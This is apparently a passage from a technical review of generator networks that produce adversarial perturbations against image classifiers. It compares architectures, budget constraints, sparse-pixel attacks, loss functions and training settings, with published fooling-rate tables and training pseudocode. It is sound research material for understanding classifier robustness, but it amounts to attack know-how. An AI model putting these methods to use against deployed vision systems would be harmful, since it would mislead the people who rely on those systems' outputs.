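The two layouts also differ in the size of the maps that most of their layers process. Every layer in a U-Net changes the map size, so a deeper U-Net has to process smaller maps. Poursaeed and colleagues used an eight-layer U-Net on 1024 × 512 pixel images. If all eight layers halve the size, the smallest maps have only 4 × 2 positions.

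The ResNet generator outperformed the U-Net in most of their experiments, although they published no side-by-side fooling rates. For universal patterns, they used the U-Net under the ℓ2 budget and the ResNet generator under the ℓ∞ budget, without explaining the choice. One possible reason is that a good ℓ2 pattern can be a single large shape, like the bird in the corner, which the U-Net's smallest feature maps can lay out as a whole, while a good ℓ∞ pattern covers the whole picture with texture.

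*ReFace* (2022), which describes an attack on face recognition systems, supports the opposite conclusion. In preliminary experiments, U-Nets were far more effective than the other architectures at the same level of perturbation, but still weaker than 30 steps of PGD. A network that reproduced the PGD perturbations would have had a lower training loss, so the U-Net was underfitting. The researchers then replaced its single convolutions and transposed convolutions with groups of residual blocks. Adding layers this way helped considerably more than adding them to the plain U-Net, and the result came close to 30-step PGD while running roughly 10,000 times faster.

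The two findings conflict only if the skip connections from encoder to decoder determined the results. Both preferred networks contain residual blocks, which add depth without further shrinking the feature maps, and these may matter more.

### One network for two kinds of perturbation

Poursaeed and colleagues used the same kind of network for universal and image-dependent perturbations and changed only the input. For an image-dependent perturbation, the input is the photograph. For a universal one, it is an array of random noise the size of a photograph, which they drew once and kept fixed. The output in the universal case therefore depends only on the weights, so the network uses 4.8 million weights to store one pattern of 150,528 numbers indirectly, and only the image-dependent version makes real use of the encoder.

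A later generator confirms that the architecture was not to blame for their weak image-dependent results against VGG-16. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, also used a ResNet generator, with a different loss and a different form of output. These are the fooling rates of both, each tested on the classifier that supplied its gradients, with generators trained on ImageNet photographs in the second case:

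| Generator | Classifier | ℓ∞ budget 7 | ℓ∞ budget 10 | ℓ∞ budget 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poursaeed and colleagues | VGG-16 | 66.9% | 80.8% | 88.5% |
| Poursaeed and colleagues | VGG-19 | 68.4% | 84.1% | 90.7% |
| Poursaeed and colleagues | Inception-v3 | 85.3% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| Naseer and colleagues | VGG-16 | 98.6% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Naseer and colleagues | VGG-19 | 98.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
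| Naseer and colleagues | Inception-v3 | 91.0% | 99.1% | 99.7% |

At a budget of 7, the later generator left VGG-16 with 1.3% accuracy, where the earlier one had left 30.0%.

The advantage of image-dependent perturbations over universal ones is clearer on harder tasks. Poursaeed and colleagues tried to make Inception-v3 predict each of ten randomly chosen target classes. With a perturbation budget of 10, image-dependent perturbations succeeded 89.1% of the time on average, compared with 52.0% for universal ones. They also attacked a segmentation network, which labels every pixel of a street scene and is usually scored by the average overlap between predicted and true regions. With the same budget, universal perturbations reduced this score to 4.0% and image-dependent ones reduced it to 2.1%.

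### How fast the generators are

Poursaeed and colleagues reported that their targeted generator took 0.28 milliseconds per photograph on two Titan Xp graphics cards, and that their slightly narrower untargeted one took 0.27 milliseconds. The street scenes measured 1024 × 512 pixels and needed larger networks, so the U-Net took 132.82 milliseconds and the ResNet generator took 335.73 milliseconds. The two performed similarly on that task, so the U-Net was the better choice where speed mattered.

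The times for photographs are probably too short. Inception-v3 takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, for which the layout in the table above needs about 30 billion multiplications. That is nine times what two of these cards can do in 0.27 milliseconds at their full rated speed. The street-scene times are plausible for this hardware. The timer for the photographs may have stopped too early, which is a common error when a program sends work to the graphics card and continues without waiting for it to finish, or the network may have been smaller than the usual layout.

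If the layout is right, the generator's true running time is at least a few milliseconds per image. That is still far less than the minutes per image that Poursaeed and colleagues cite for a strong iterative attack, but the generator loses its speed advantage over FGSM in this case. Inception-v3 needs about 6 billion multiplications for each forward or backward pass, so a single FGSM step against it takes less computation than one pass through the generator.

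### Outputting a perturbation or a whole image

A network that takes an image can output either a perturbation for the attacker to add to the image or the complete altered image. Baluja and Fischer tried both against Inception-ResNet-v2, an ImageNet classifier. They trained a separate network for each of four target classes and tested each on 1,000 images. The table gives the share of images that the classifier assigned to the target class.

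| Network | Output | Weights | Binoculars | Soccer ball | Volcano | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's first layers, then transposed convolutions | Perturbation | 3.4 million | 66.0% | 56.5% | 0.2% | 43.2% |
| Strided convolutions, then dense layers | Perturbation | 233.7 million | 79.9% | 78.8% | 0.0% | 85.6% |
| Classifier's first layers, then transposed convolutions | Whole image | 3.4 million | 83.0% | 92.1% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
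| Convolutions with resizing | Whole image | 3.8 million | 69.8% | 61.4% | 91.1% | 80.2% |
| Strided convolutions, then transposed convolutions | Whole image | 12.8 million | 56.6% | 75.0% | 87.3% | 79.1% |

Baluja and Fischer concluded that outputting the whole image works better than outputting a perturbation. The clearest evidence is that the one network tested in both forms did better on every target when it output the whole image. The other evidence depends heavily on the volcano class, where both perturbation networks failed completely, even though the researchers had tuned the training settings on that class. On the other three classes, the perturbation network with dense layers averaged 81%, ahead of two of the three whole-image networks.

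Comparing these rates is also problematic because the training loss penalised the distance between the altered image and the original but did not cap it. A network could therefore achieve a higher rate by changing the image more.

This is the closest to a direct test of how to enlarge the maps. The network that used resizing averaged 76% over the four targets, and the one that used strided and transposed convolutions averaged 75%. The transposed convolutions tended to leave checkerboards in the altered images, while resizing gave smooth images. The two networks also differed in size and in how they shrank the image, so their similar averages do not show that the method of enlarging has no effect. The best of the five used the classifier's own trained layers as its initial encoder, which may have mattered more than anything in the decoder.

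On handwritten digits, the generator's architecture affected the success rate less than the weight on the distance penalty did. Baluja and Fischer compared a purely dense network, one with three convolutions followed by a dense layer, and one with convolutions and transposed convolutions. With the strongest penalty, the networks succeeded on 69.1%, 61.8% and 66.6% of images, respectively, and with the weakest, on 95.9%, 89.2% and 91.4%. Giving the networks the activations of the classifier's second-to-last layer as an extra input changed the success rates by only a few percentage points in most cases.

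The two kinds of output altered images very differently. The ImageNet networks that output a perturbation added nearly the same pattern to every photograph, along the edges or in the corners. With soccer ball as the target, the network with dense layers put part of a ghostly ball in the same place in every picture. Baluja and Fischer suggest that a change in the corner disturbs the scores of the other classes less, and their loss rewarded keeping those scores in order. So a network that takes an image as input can still produce what is effectively a universal perturbation.

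The whole-image networks altered each photograph differently, partly because they copied images poorly. Shrinking an image loses the exact position of its edges, so the networks smoothed the edges to limit the penalty for copying errors. Because some error at the edges was unavoidable, adversarial changes there added little to the penalty. In a picture of a dog, many of the networks left the sky almost untouched and made large changes around the edges of the dog's face.

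Poursaeed and colleagues considered generating either the whole adversarial image or only the perturbation, and chose the perturbation because it made the size of the change easier to control. Naseer and colleagues went back to generating the whole image but clipped each pixel to within ε of its original value, as iterative attacks do. If ε is 10, a pixel with an original value of 120 becomes 130 whether the generator outputs 131 or 255.

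The generator no longer needs to learn to copy the photograph, because applying this limit to its output afterwards keeps the final image close to the original. The perturbation is the clipped difference between the generator's output and the photograph, so it varies with the photograph even if the output does not. For example, a generator that always produced plain grey would brighten the dark areas of each photograph and darken the light ones.

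### What each part of the generator does

In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) used the architecture of Naseer and colleagues and examined its parts separately. They passed an image through a generator trained against ResNet-152, averaged each block's feature maps, and displayed the averages as images.

After the shrinking layers, the pictures showed the object's distinctive features and no significant noise. The noise appeared in the residual blocks, which seemed to suppress or reverse the features that the earlier layers had extracted. The enlarging layers then gradually rebuilt an image from the altered features. Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that the shrinking layers are essential for transfer to other classifiers, because the residual blocks can attack only the features that reach them.

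The residual blocks have also been compared to an iterative attack. The formulas are similar, since PGD repeatedly adds a small step to the image and a chain of residual blocks repeatedly adds a correction F(x) to the feature maps. But PGD computes each step from a fresh gradient of the classifier, while the blocks compute their corrections with weights fixed by training and don't use the classifier. The comparison fits the result in *ReFace*, where adding residual blocks brought the generator close to 30-step PGD.

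This evidence is only suggestive. Averaging over all the maps can hide noise in just a few of them, and positive and negative values cancel. A better test of what each group of blocks contributes would be to remove or freeze one group and measure how much the fooling rate drops.

A second comparison supports the point about the shrinking layers. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained two variants of the generator that transferred better than the basic version in most of their tests. On a photograph of an aircraft, the shrinking layers of both variants responded more strongly to the aircraft, while those of the basic version responded more to the background.

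### Combining an image with a random code

An encoder-decoder generator normally gives one perturbation per image. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, added a random choice in the middle:

1. The encoder turns the image into feature maps.
2. From these maps, the network computes a probability for each of K categories, where K is the number of classes.
3. It draws one category at random according to these probabilities.
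4. The decoder receives the feature maps, the drawn category and the true label of the image, and outputs the perturbation.

A random draw normally blocks gradients, because a small change in the probabilities usually leaves the drawn category the same. During training, the network therefore uses the Gumbel-softmax trick, which replaces the draw with a smooth approximation that gradients can pass through.

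This code depends on the image, unlike the one in NAG, because the image determines how likely each category is. It also allows far fewer perturbations, with at most ten for each image and label on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Bose and colleagues suggest that the category may act as a target class for the attack, but this is an intuition about the design, not a measured result.

The output is a cross between a perturbation and a whole image. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the decoder produces a complete picture g, and the perturbation is ε · (g − x). Adding it to the photograph x gives

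(1 − ε) · x + ε · g,

a blend of the two pictures. With the budget of 0.03125 that they used on CIFAR-10, the result is about 97% photograph and 3% generated picture. Such a blend can never leave the valid range of pixel values, but it cannot use the whole budget everywhere. A mid-grey pixel can move by only half of ε, and a white pixel can only become darker. In the examples that Bose and colleagues display, the generator left white backgrounds alone.

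The extra input can also be a second image. *AIM* (2025) describes a small module that feeds a guiding image into an existing generator. For a targeted attack, the guiding image is an example of the class that the classifier should mistake the photograph for. The module improved the transfer of targeted attacks, but its untargeted attacks only matched the best existing methods.

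## Keeping the pattern within its budget

A generator's layers can output numbers of any size, so every generator needs a last step that fits its output to the budget. This step also affects training, because the loss gradient passes back through it to reach the weights. Generators that output a whole image need a different formula from those that output only the perturbation. In the table, u is the raw output, x is the photograph, and ‖u‖ is either the ℓ2 or the ℓ∞ norm.

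| Method | Used by | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh | NAG | δ = ε · tanh(u) |
| Norm scaling | Poursaeed and colleagues | δ = u · min(1, ε / ‖u‖) |
| Growing scale factor | UAN | δ = ω · u, with ω rising to at most ε / ‖u‖ |
| Clipping around the image | Naseer and colleagues; Zhang, Li and colleagues | x′ = min(x + ε, max(u, x − ε)) |

Tanh bounds each value separately. A small change in u changes δ by ε · (1 − tanh²(u)) times that amount. With ε = 10, this factor is 10 at u = 0, about 0.7 at u = 2 and about 0.01 at u = 4. A value that is close to the edge of the budget and has the wrong sign can therefore take many training steps to correct.

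Norm scaling multiplies the whole pattern by one factor, which preserves the proportions between pixels. It works for both kinds of budget, whereas tanh and clipping limit each value separately, so they enforce only an ℓ∞ budget. A pattern that already fits the budget is unchanged. Above the budget, doubling the raw output u gives the same scaled pattern δ, so the gradient can change the pattern's shape but does not push the raw output to grow or shrink.

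In the UAN, Hayes and Danezis started with a small ω, for example ε / (10 · ‖u‖), which uses a tenth of the budget, and raised it whenever the training loss stopped falling. They also added a penalty of 4 · ‖δ‖ to the loss to favour smaller patterns. If the program recomputes ω for every new pattern, the schedule alone sets the size of δ, so the penalty is constant and has no effect on training. The penalty matters only if ω stays fixed between increases. Its strength also depends on the norm. With pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, a pattern at the full ℓ∞ budget of 10 levels adds 0.16 to the loss, while one at the full ℓ2 budget of 2000 adds 31.

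Clipping passes the gradient through unchanged when the output is within ε of the original pixel value, and blocks it outside that range. Training still works because the generator uses the same kernels at every position, so gradients from unclipped pixels also change the output at clipped ones.

### A three-pixel example

In this example, a raw perturbation has the values 40, 5 and −5, and the ℓ∞ budget is 10. The last column shows how much each result changes per unit of change in its own raw value. For tanh, the example uses 10 · tanh(u/10), where u is the raw value, so that small values stay almost unchanged.

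| Method | Result | Gradient factors |
|---|---|---|
| Norm scaling | 10, 1.25, −1.25 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Clipping | 10, 5, −5 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Tanh | 9.99, 4.62, −4.62 | 0.001, 0.79, 0.79 |

Norm scaling divides every value by four because of one outlier. In a full-size pattern, one extreme value can shrink the other 150,527 in the same way. The UAN's scale factor would start with 1, 0.125 and −0.125 and end with the same result as norm scaling.

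Training can correct the outlier, however, because the outlier affects the other two pixels. Raising it from 40 to 41 lowers the second result from 1.25 to 1.22. So if larger changes in the other pixels would fool the classifier better, the gradient update lowers the 40.

Clipping leaves the 5 and −5 unchanged, but the 40 receives no gradient. If −10 would work better at that pixel, the output could move there only through changes to weights shared with other pixels. Tanh is a compromise that shrinks the 5 and −5 slightly and gives the 40 a very weak gradient. Published fooling rates do not show which method is best, because the generators also differ in architecture and loss.

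### What the two budgets allow

A pattern of 224 × 224 × 3 values at ±10 everywhere has an ℓ2 length of 10 · √150,528, or about 3,880. The usual ℓ2 budget of 2000 allows a root-mean-square change of 5.2 levels over the whole image. It also allows changes of 10 levels in 27% of the values, or of 50 levels in a square of 23 × 23 pixels, which is about 1% of the image.

The linear model that explains FGSM also shows why training uses the two budgets differently. For a weight vector w, the most effective perturbations are

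ε · sign(w) under ℓ∞, and ε · w / ‖w‖₂ under ℓ2.

An ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so every pixel changes by the full amount allowed. An ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of the changes across all pixels, and the largest changes go to the pixels to which the model is most sensitive.

This agrees with the patterns that Poursaeed and colleagues found, which were bird-like under ℓ2 and spread out under ℓ∞. They suggest that the generator produced a bird because that fooled the classifier on the most images. But the two patterns also came from different generators trained against different classifiers, a U-Net against VGG-16 and a ResNet generator against VGG-19.

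The ℓ2 patterns also fooled the classifiers more often, at rates of 93.9% on VGG-16 and 94.9% on VGG-19, compared with 83.7% and 80.1% under ℓ∞. The choice of generator probably does not explain the whole gap, because the original search algorithm, which uses no generator, also did better under ℓ2 (90.3% against 78.8% on VGG-16). Hayes and Danezis used one architecture for both budgets and found smaller differences, with error rates under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ of 86.0% and 84.6% on VGG-19, 91.4% and 88.1% on ResNet-152, and 76.5% and 77.1% on Inception-v3.

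Hayes and Danezis defined their budget as 4% of the image's own norm, which they treat as equivalent to 10 levels or an ℓ2 length of 2000. This holds for an image of average norm, but for a dark photograph with half that norm, 4% would allow only 5 levels or a length of 1000.

### The valid pixel range

Adding a perturbation can push a pixel value below 0 or above 255, so a last clip brings the image back into range:

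x′ = min(255, max(0, x + δ)).

Clipping pixel values to the range 0 to 255 can shrink the planned changes. A pixel at 252 with a planned change of +10 gains only 3 levels, and a pixel at 4 with a planned change of −10 loses only 4. On a pure white background, clipping leaves only the changes that darken the image, and on pure black it leaves only those that brighten it. If half the planned changes in such an area are +10 and half are −10, clipping reduces the ℓ2 length of the pattern there by 29%.

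Both Poursaeed et al. and Hayes and Danezis also apply this clip during training, so that the surrogate classifies images that could really exist. When a pixel value is clipped, that photograph provides no gradient for it. This matters little for a universal pattern, because other photographs are darker or lighter at the same spot and still provide a gradient. But a universal pattern can't adapt to each image to avoid being clipped, whereas an image-dependent generator can learn to darken white areas and brighten black ones.

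### Changing only a few pixels

A budget can also limit how many pixels change, a count known as the ℓ0 norm. The changes may then be large enough to see, as long as the content of the picture stays the same. He, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack*, trained a generator called TSAA for this purpose. An encoder feeds two decoders. One outputs the size of the change for each colour value, r, and the other outputs a mask m with one number per pixel. The perturbation is their product,

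δ = r · m,

so a pixel changes only where the mask is 1.

The mask decoder produces numbers between 0 and 1, and a threshold of 0.5 turns them into zeros and ones. Like a random draw, the threshold blocks gradients, so during training TSAA applies it to a random half of the mask values and lets gradients reach the decoder through the rest. At test time, TSAA applies the threshold to every value. The loss has one term for fooling the surrogate, one for the sum of the mask, and one that pulls the unrounded numbers towards 0 or 1.

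He et al. tested these choices against Inception-v3 with no limit on the size of each change. The full method changed 0.46% of the pixels and fooled the surrogate on 61.2% of images. Without random rounding in training, the fooling rate fell to 19.9% with about the same number of pixels changed. When they removed the mask and penalised the size of δ directly, the generator changed 82.9% of the pixels, because the penalty shrank many changes without making them exactly zero.

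A perturbation that changes few pixels can still be large. In a 299 × 299 image, 0.46% of the pixels is about 411. Changing every colour value in those pixels by 128 levels would give an ℓ2 length of about 4,500, close to the 5,180 from changing every colour value in the image by 10 levels.

With the usual ℓ∞ budget of 10, a sparse pattern has to change many more pixels. The table compares TSAA at several settings with two generators that change nearly every pixel. All used Inception-v3 as the surrogate.

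| Generator | Pixels changed | Fooling rate, Inception-v3 | Fooling rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poursaeed and colleagues | 99.0% | 91.6% | 82.4% |
| Naseer and colleagues | 99.9% | 98.1% | 89.0% |
| TSAA | 39.3% | 99.1% | 86.8% |
| TSAA | 27.5% | 97.8% | 70.9% |
| TSAA | 14.5% | 87.7% | 45.3% |
| TSAA | 8.0% | 71.4% | 32.8% |

A generator can leave about 60% of the pixels untouched with little loss in attack success. If it leaves more untouched, success on ResNet-50 drops much faster than success on the surrogate.

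*Transferable Structural Sparse Adversarial Attack Via Exact Group Sparsity Training* (Ming, Ren and colleagues, 2024) also controls where the changes go. Its attack, EGS-TSSA, divides the image into small blocks, ranks them by their importance to the surrogate's decision, and allows changes only in the top 60%. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and about 14% of pixels changed, the attack raised average success on three other classifiers from 41.6% to 48.0%. But it needs the surrogate's gradients to rank the blocks of every new image, so the attacker can no longer discard the surrogate after training.

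### Density feedback control

The weight of the mask penalty, λ, determines how many pixels a sparse generator changes, but nobody knows in advance how many a given λ will change. Ming and colleagues found that a large λ soon drives the whole mask to zero, while a small one leaves too many pixels in it. The usual remedy is to retrain with another value.

Song and Jung (2026), in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, instead adjust λ after every epoch, meaning one pass over the training images. They measure the share of pixels changed, ρ, compare it with the target ρ*, and compute

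e = (ρ − ρ*) / ρ*,
v ← (1 − c) · v + κ · e,
λ ← max(0, λ + v).

Here κ sets the size of the adjustments, v starts at zero, and c determines how much of the previous adjustment carries over. Suppose the target is 10%, λ and κ start at 0.0001, and c is 0.5. If the generator changes 60% of the pixels, e is 5 and λ rises to 0.0006. If it then changes only 5%, e is −0.5, but λ still rises to 0.0008 because half of the earlier increase carries over. With c = 1, nothing would carry over and λ would fall to 0.00055.

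The experiments show the same overshoot. With c = 0.5, the share fell to about 4%, then recovered, ending at 10.8%. With c = 1, it stayed within one percentage point of the target from the eighth epoch on.

Song and Jung applied the method to TSAA, EGS-TSSA and GPG. GPG is a 2026 attack by Jiang and colleagues that trains the pixel changes to resemble PGD perturbations. The surrogate was ResNet-50, the ℓ∞ budget was 10 levels, and the target was to change 10% of pixels. The victim models were five convolutional networks and five transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. Each cell gives the result with fixed λ, then with feedback.

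| Attack | Pixels changed | Success, convolutional victims | Success, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPG | 11.7% → 10.8% | 33.0% → 42.1% | 9.1% → 13.5% |
| TSAA | 10.9% → 10.0% | 25.2% → 40.8% | 7.5% → 12.7% |
| EGS-TSSA | 10.2% → 10.9% | 29.2% → 29.5% | 8.9% → 8.5% |

The method met its target, although TSAA needed a lower starting λ because the default value removed every pixel. The gains in success rate are less certain. Among the convolutional victim models, they were largest on DenseNet-161 and on Wide ResNet-50, which has a similar architecture to the surrogate. GPG and TSAA both did worse on Inception-v3 and VGG-16.

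The TSAA baseline also looks weak. On DenseNet-161, Song and Jung measured a success rate of 28.7% with fixed λ and 59.1% with feedback. The original TSAA paper by He and colleagues reported 51.2% with a similar share of pixels. The test images and success measures differ somewhat, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Feedback gains about 8 points over the original figure, compared with about 30 over Song and Jung's baseline.

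To find out why feedback helps, Song and Jung restored the pixels that GPG's mask had dropped since the previous epoch and compared the result with adding the same number of random pixels. With fixed λ, restoring the dropped pixels raised success by 4.7 to 7.6 percentage points more than adding random ones. With feedback, the difference was 0.8 to 4.1 points, so the generator was discarding fewer useful pixels. EGS-TSSA benefits less from feedback because its block ranking rules out many locations regardless of λ. The GPG measurements come from a single random seed.

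With a fixed λ, more than 60% of the GPG and TSAA perturbations changed over 10% of the pixels. When Song and Jung counted those as failures, average success over the ten victims was 8.0% for GPG and 6.4% for TSAA, compared with 13.6% for the best iterative attack. Feedback raised the success rates to 13.7% for GPG and 15.7% for TSAA, but it controls only the average number of changed pixels. To enforce a limit on each image more closely, Song and Jung suggest adjusting λ according to the images with the most changed pixels instead of the average.

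## Training the generator against a frozen classifier

Once its output fits the budget, a generator can start training against the frozen surrogate.

In NAG, Mopuri and colleagues use 32 images per step for large classifiers and 64 for small ones, with a new code for each image. With G as the generator and f as the surrogate, a step looks like this:

```
put f in evaluation mode and freeze its weights
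for each batch of images x:
    c    = label that f predicts for each clean image
    z    = one new random code per image
    δ    = 10 · tanh(G(z))
    x′   = x + δ, clipped to the range 0 to 255
    q    = probability that f gives to c on x′
    loss = average of −log(1 − q) over the batch
    pass the gradient of the loss back through f to G
    move G's weights one step down the gradient
```

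This version leaves out NAG's variety term and adds the clip to the valid pixel range. For an image-dependent generator, G(x) replaces G(z).

By the chain rule, the gradient for a generator weight w is

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂x′ · ∂x′/∂δ · ∂δ/∂w.

The factor ∂L/∂x′ comes from the surrogate and shows how each pixel affects the loss. FGSM uses the sign of such a gradient to change the pixels directly, whereas generator training uses the gradient to update G's weights. All the images in a batch share these weights, so each update is a compromise between the images.

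Freezing the surrogate means keeping its weights fixed while still letting gradients pass through it. Switching off gradient tracking for the whole surrogate would also stop gradients from reaching the generator, which would then learn nothing. The surrogate also needs to be in evaluation mode. In training mode, batch normalisation would take its statistics from the perturbed images and update its stored averages, so the surrogate would change even with fixed weights. Freezing also reduces the surrogate's usual training computation by about a third, because it needs no gradients for its own weights.

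### Losses based on the original label

The surrogate's last layer gives each class a score s, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of the original label c is

q = exp(s_c) / Σ exp(s_i).

A classifier trains by minimising the cross-entropy, −log q. To attack it, NAG minimises −log(1 − q), and Poursaeed and colleagues minimise the negative logarithm of the cross-entropy, −log(−log q). Neither uses the obvious loss, log q, which is the negative of the cross-entropy.

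Each table cell gives the value at q = 0.9, where the surrogate still classifies the image correctly, followed by the value at q = 0.1, where it has usually switched to another label. Logarithms are natural. The last column shows how strongly the loss pushes down the score s_c. It equals the slope in q multiplied by q(1 − q), the rate at which q changes with s_c.

| Loss | Value | Slope in q | Slope in the score |
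|---|---|---|---|
| Negative cross-entropy, log q | −0.11, −2.30 | 1.1, 10.0 | 0.10, 0.90 |
| NAG, −log(1 − q) | 2.30, 0.11 | 10.0, 1.1 | 0.90, 0.10 |
| Poursaeed and colleagues, −log(−log q) | 2.25, −0.83 | 10.5, 4.3 | 0.95, 0.39 |

For a single image, the choice between these losses does not affect FGSM or PGD. All three losses increase with q and depend on nothing else, so their pixel gradients have the same signs. The choice does matter in generator training, where all images share the same weights, because the loss's slope with respect to q determines how much each image contributes to the weight updates.

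Suppose that late in training eight perturbed images out of ten fool the classifier, with q at 0.1 for those eight and at 0.9 for the other two. The eight then supply 31% of the total push with NAG's loss, 62% with the loss of Poursaeed and colleagues, and 97% with the negative cross-entropy. NAG's loss therefore puts most of the push on the two images that don't yet fool the classifier, while the negative cross-entropy puts nearly all of it on images that already do. With the loss of Poursaeed and colleagues, the continued push on the eight may stop them from switching back when the pattern changes.

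This holds only if the program takes the outer logarithm separately for each image, as in Poursaeed and colleagues' formula. If it averages the cross-entropy over the batch first, the logarithm rescales every image's gradient by the same factor, so the fooled images again contribute 97% of the gradient. The rescaling itself has little effect with Adam, the usual optimiser, because Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient.

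The two losses also use different labels. NAG lowers the probability of the label that the surrogate predicted for the clean image, so it needs no labelled data. Poursaeed and colleagues use the true label. Zhang, Li and colleagues report that VGG-16 classifies only 70.14% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. For the images it misclassifies, lowering the true label's score does not directly change the predicted label, so the fooling rate may not improve.

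### The least-likely class and the margin loss

Poursaeed and colleagues also tried pushing each image towards the class to which the surrogate gave the lowest probability on the clean version. The loss is log(−log p), where p is the probability of that class on the perturbed image. A universal pattern cannot send every image to its own target class, but an untargeted attack succeeds if the image ends up with any other label.

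Here the logarithm has the awkward effect of giving the most weight to images that have nearly reached their assigned class. The gradient on the least-likely class's score has a magnitude of 0.05 when p is one in a hundred million, 0.39 when p is 0.1 and 0.95 when p is 0.9. Even so, Poursaeed and colleagues found this loss competitive with −log(−log q) and used it for their universal ℓ∞ patterns against VGG-16 and VGG-19.

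Hayes and Danezis adapted their loss from a 2017 iterative attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. It compares the original label with its strongest rival:

L = max( log q − log r, −κ ),

where r is the highest probability among the other classes. The softmax denominator cancels in the subtraction, so log q − log r is simply the difference between the two scores.

With q = 0.9 and r = 0.05, the loss is log 18, or 2.89. Minimizing it pushes the original label's score down and the rival's up, each with a slope of 1. Hayes and Danezis set κ to 0, so the loss and its slope become zero as soon as the rival overtakes the original label. For example, an image with q = 0.1 and r = 0.3 contributes nothing.

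The margin loss therefore shows whether the label has changed, which can't be determined from q alone. If q is 0.1 but every rival label has a probability below 0.05, the surrogate still gives the original label. The margin loss keeps its full slope for this image, while the slope of NAG's loss has already dropped to 0.1. With κ = 0, however, many images end up just across the boundary, where a small change in the pattern can return them to the original label. Setting κ to 2.3 would keep the margin loss active until the rival was ten times as probable as the original label.

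There is little direct evidence on which loss is best for a generator. Poursaeed and colleagues report that a loss based on scores, like Carlini and Wagner's, worked best against Inception-v3. Xiao and colleagues list results for PGD against an adversarially trained digit classifier, whose accuracy was 93.66% when PGD used the cross-entropy and 93.79% when it used the margin loss. The difference is negligible, but PGD perturbs each image separately, so the comparison gives no evidence about how a generator's loss should weight different images.

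### Whether to train a discriminator

AdvGAN, the generator of Xiao and colleagues, trains a discriminator D alongside G. Its full objective is

L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge,

with

L_GAN = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x + G(x)))],
L_hinge = E[max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)].

L_adv is the targeted-attack version of a margin loss for fooling the surrogate. D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is a clean image. The discriminator trains to raise L_GAN and the generator to lower it. L_hinge penalises a perturbation only when its ℓ2 length exceeds c. The coefficients α and β weight the terms.

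The logarithm in L_GAN gives the generator too little gradient when the discriminator easily recognises perturbed images. If D gives a perturbed image a 0.01 probability of being real, the slope of the loss with respect to the discriminator's score before the sigmoid has a magnitude of only 0.01, and the generator learns almost nothing about how to make its images look more natural. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained with a least-squares loss, in which the generator minimises (D − 1)². If D is an unbounded score, the slope at D = 0.01 has a magnitude of almost 2.

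Jiang, Qiao and colleagues (2019) made the same change for stability in *Cycle-Consistent Adversarial GAN*. But their discriminator ends in a sigmoid, which limits its score to between 0 and 1 and reduces the slope at a score of 0.01 to about 0.02. This removes most of the formula's benefit.

CycleAdvGAN trains one generator to perturb images and another to restore them. The first generator's discriminator compares the perturbed images with images produced by FGSM or its iterative version, rather than with clean images. It therefore rewards imitation of an existing attack more than a natural appearance.

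The main evidence for AdvGAN's discriminator comes from handwritten digits. With the same ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, Xiao and colleagues compared three objectives:

| Objective | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| L_adv plus the ℓ2 length of the perturbation | 86.2% |
| L_adv plus L_hinge | 91.1% |
| Full objective with discriminator | 98.3% |

The improvement from the first row to the second makes sense, because a penalty on length discourages even small perturbations, while L_hinge penalizes only those longer than c. The improvement from the discriminator is harder to explain, because requiring images to look natural cannot raise the best success rate possible within a fixed budget. The discriminator must have helped training find a better solution, and tuning the other settings might have had the same effect.

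Xiao and colleagues also tested whether the images looked natural. They perturbed 100 photographs with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 (about 2.5 levels out of 255) and fooled Inception-v3 every time. In 500 comparisons, people picked the perturbed image as more realistic 49.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing. But a change of 2.5 levels is hard to see whatever produced it, and the test did not include a generator trained without a discriminator.

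"Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks" suggests that realistic adversarial images may get past defences more often. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on images from iterative attacks, AdvGAN succeeded 29.5% of the time and FGSM 22.8%. The comparison doesn't include a version of AdvGAN without the discriminator, so the advantage could come from the generator rather than from the realism of its images.

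Adding a discriminator weakened Poursaeed and colleagues' universal patterns and barely changed the strength of Zhao and colleagues' attack on image search. It also adds a second network to train and another loss weight to tune. Starting without one is sensible when the ℓ∞ budget is 10 or less, since the budget already keeps the changes faint. A discriminator is more worth trying with a large budget, such as the 0.3 used on digits, where an unrestricted pattern would be easy to see.

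### How many images and how many passes

Mopuri and colleagues trained NAG against ResNet-152 on image sets of five different sizes, each with the same number of images from every class. They tested the resulting patterns on ResNet-152 and on three classifiers not used in training.

| Training images | Fooling rate, ResNet-152 | Average fooling rate, other classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61.54% | 39.46% |
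| 2,000 | 73.19% | 45.12% |
| 4,000 | 78.18% | 51.87% |
| 10,000 | 87.24% | 62.94% |
| 50,000 | 91.16% | 67.45% |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 images added 26 percentage points on ResNet-152, while the next 40,000 images added only 4. Ten images per class is therefore a reasonable starting point.

Shorter training, rather than a lack of variety in the images, may partly explain the worse results for small training sets. Mopuri and colleagues allowed at most 100 passes over the training set. If the same limit applied to every set, the generator with 1,000 images was trained on no more than 100,000 perturbed images, whereas the one with 10,000 needed at least 600,000 before it stopped improving.

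Hayes and Danezis found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-101. Training the generator on 50 images raised the classifier's error rate from about 6% on clean images to 17.1%. Training on 10,000 images raised it to 80.2%, and training on the full set of 50,000 raised it to 85.1%. They conclude that the number of images makes no significant difference, but their figures support this only for sets of about 10,000 or more.

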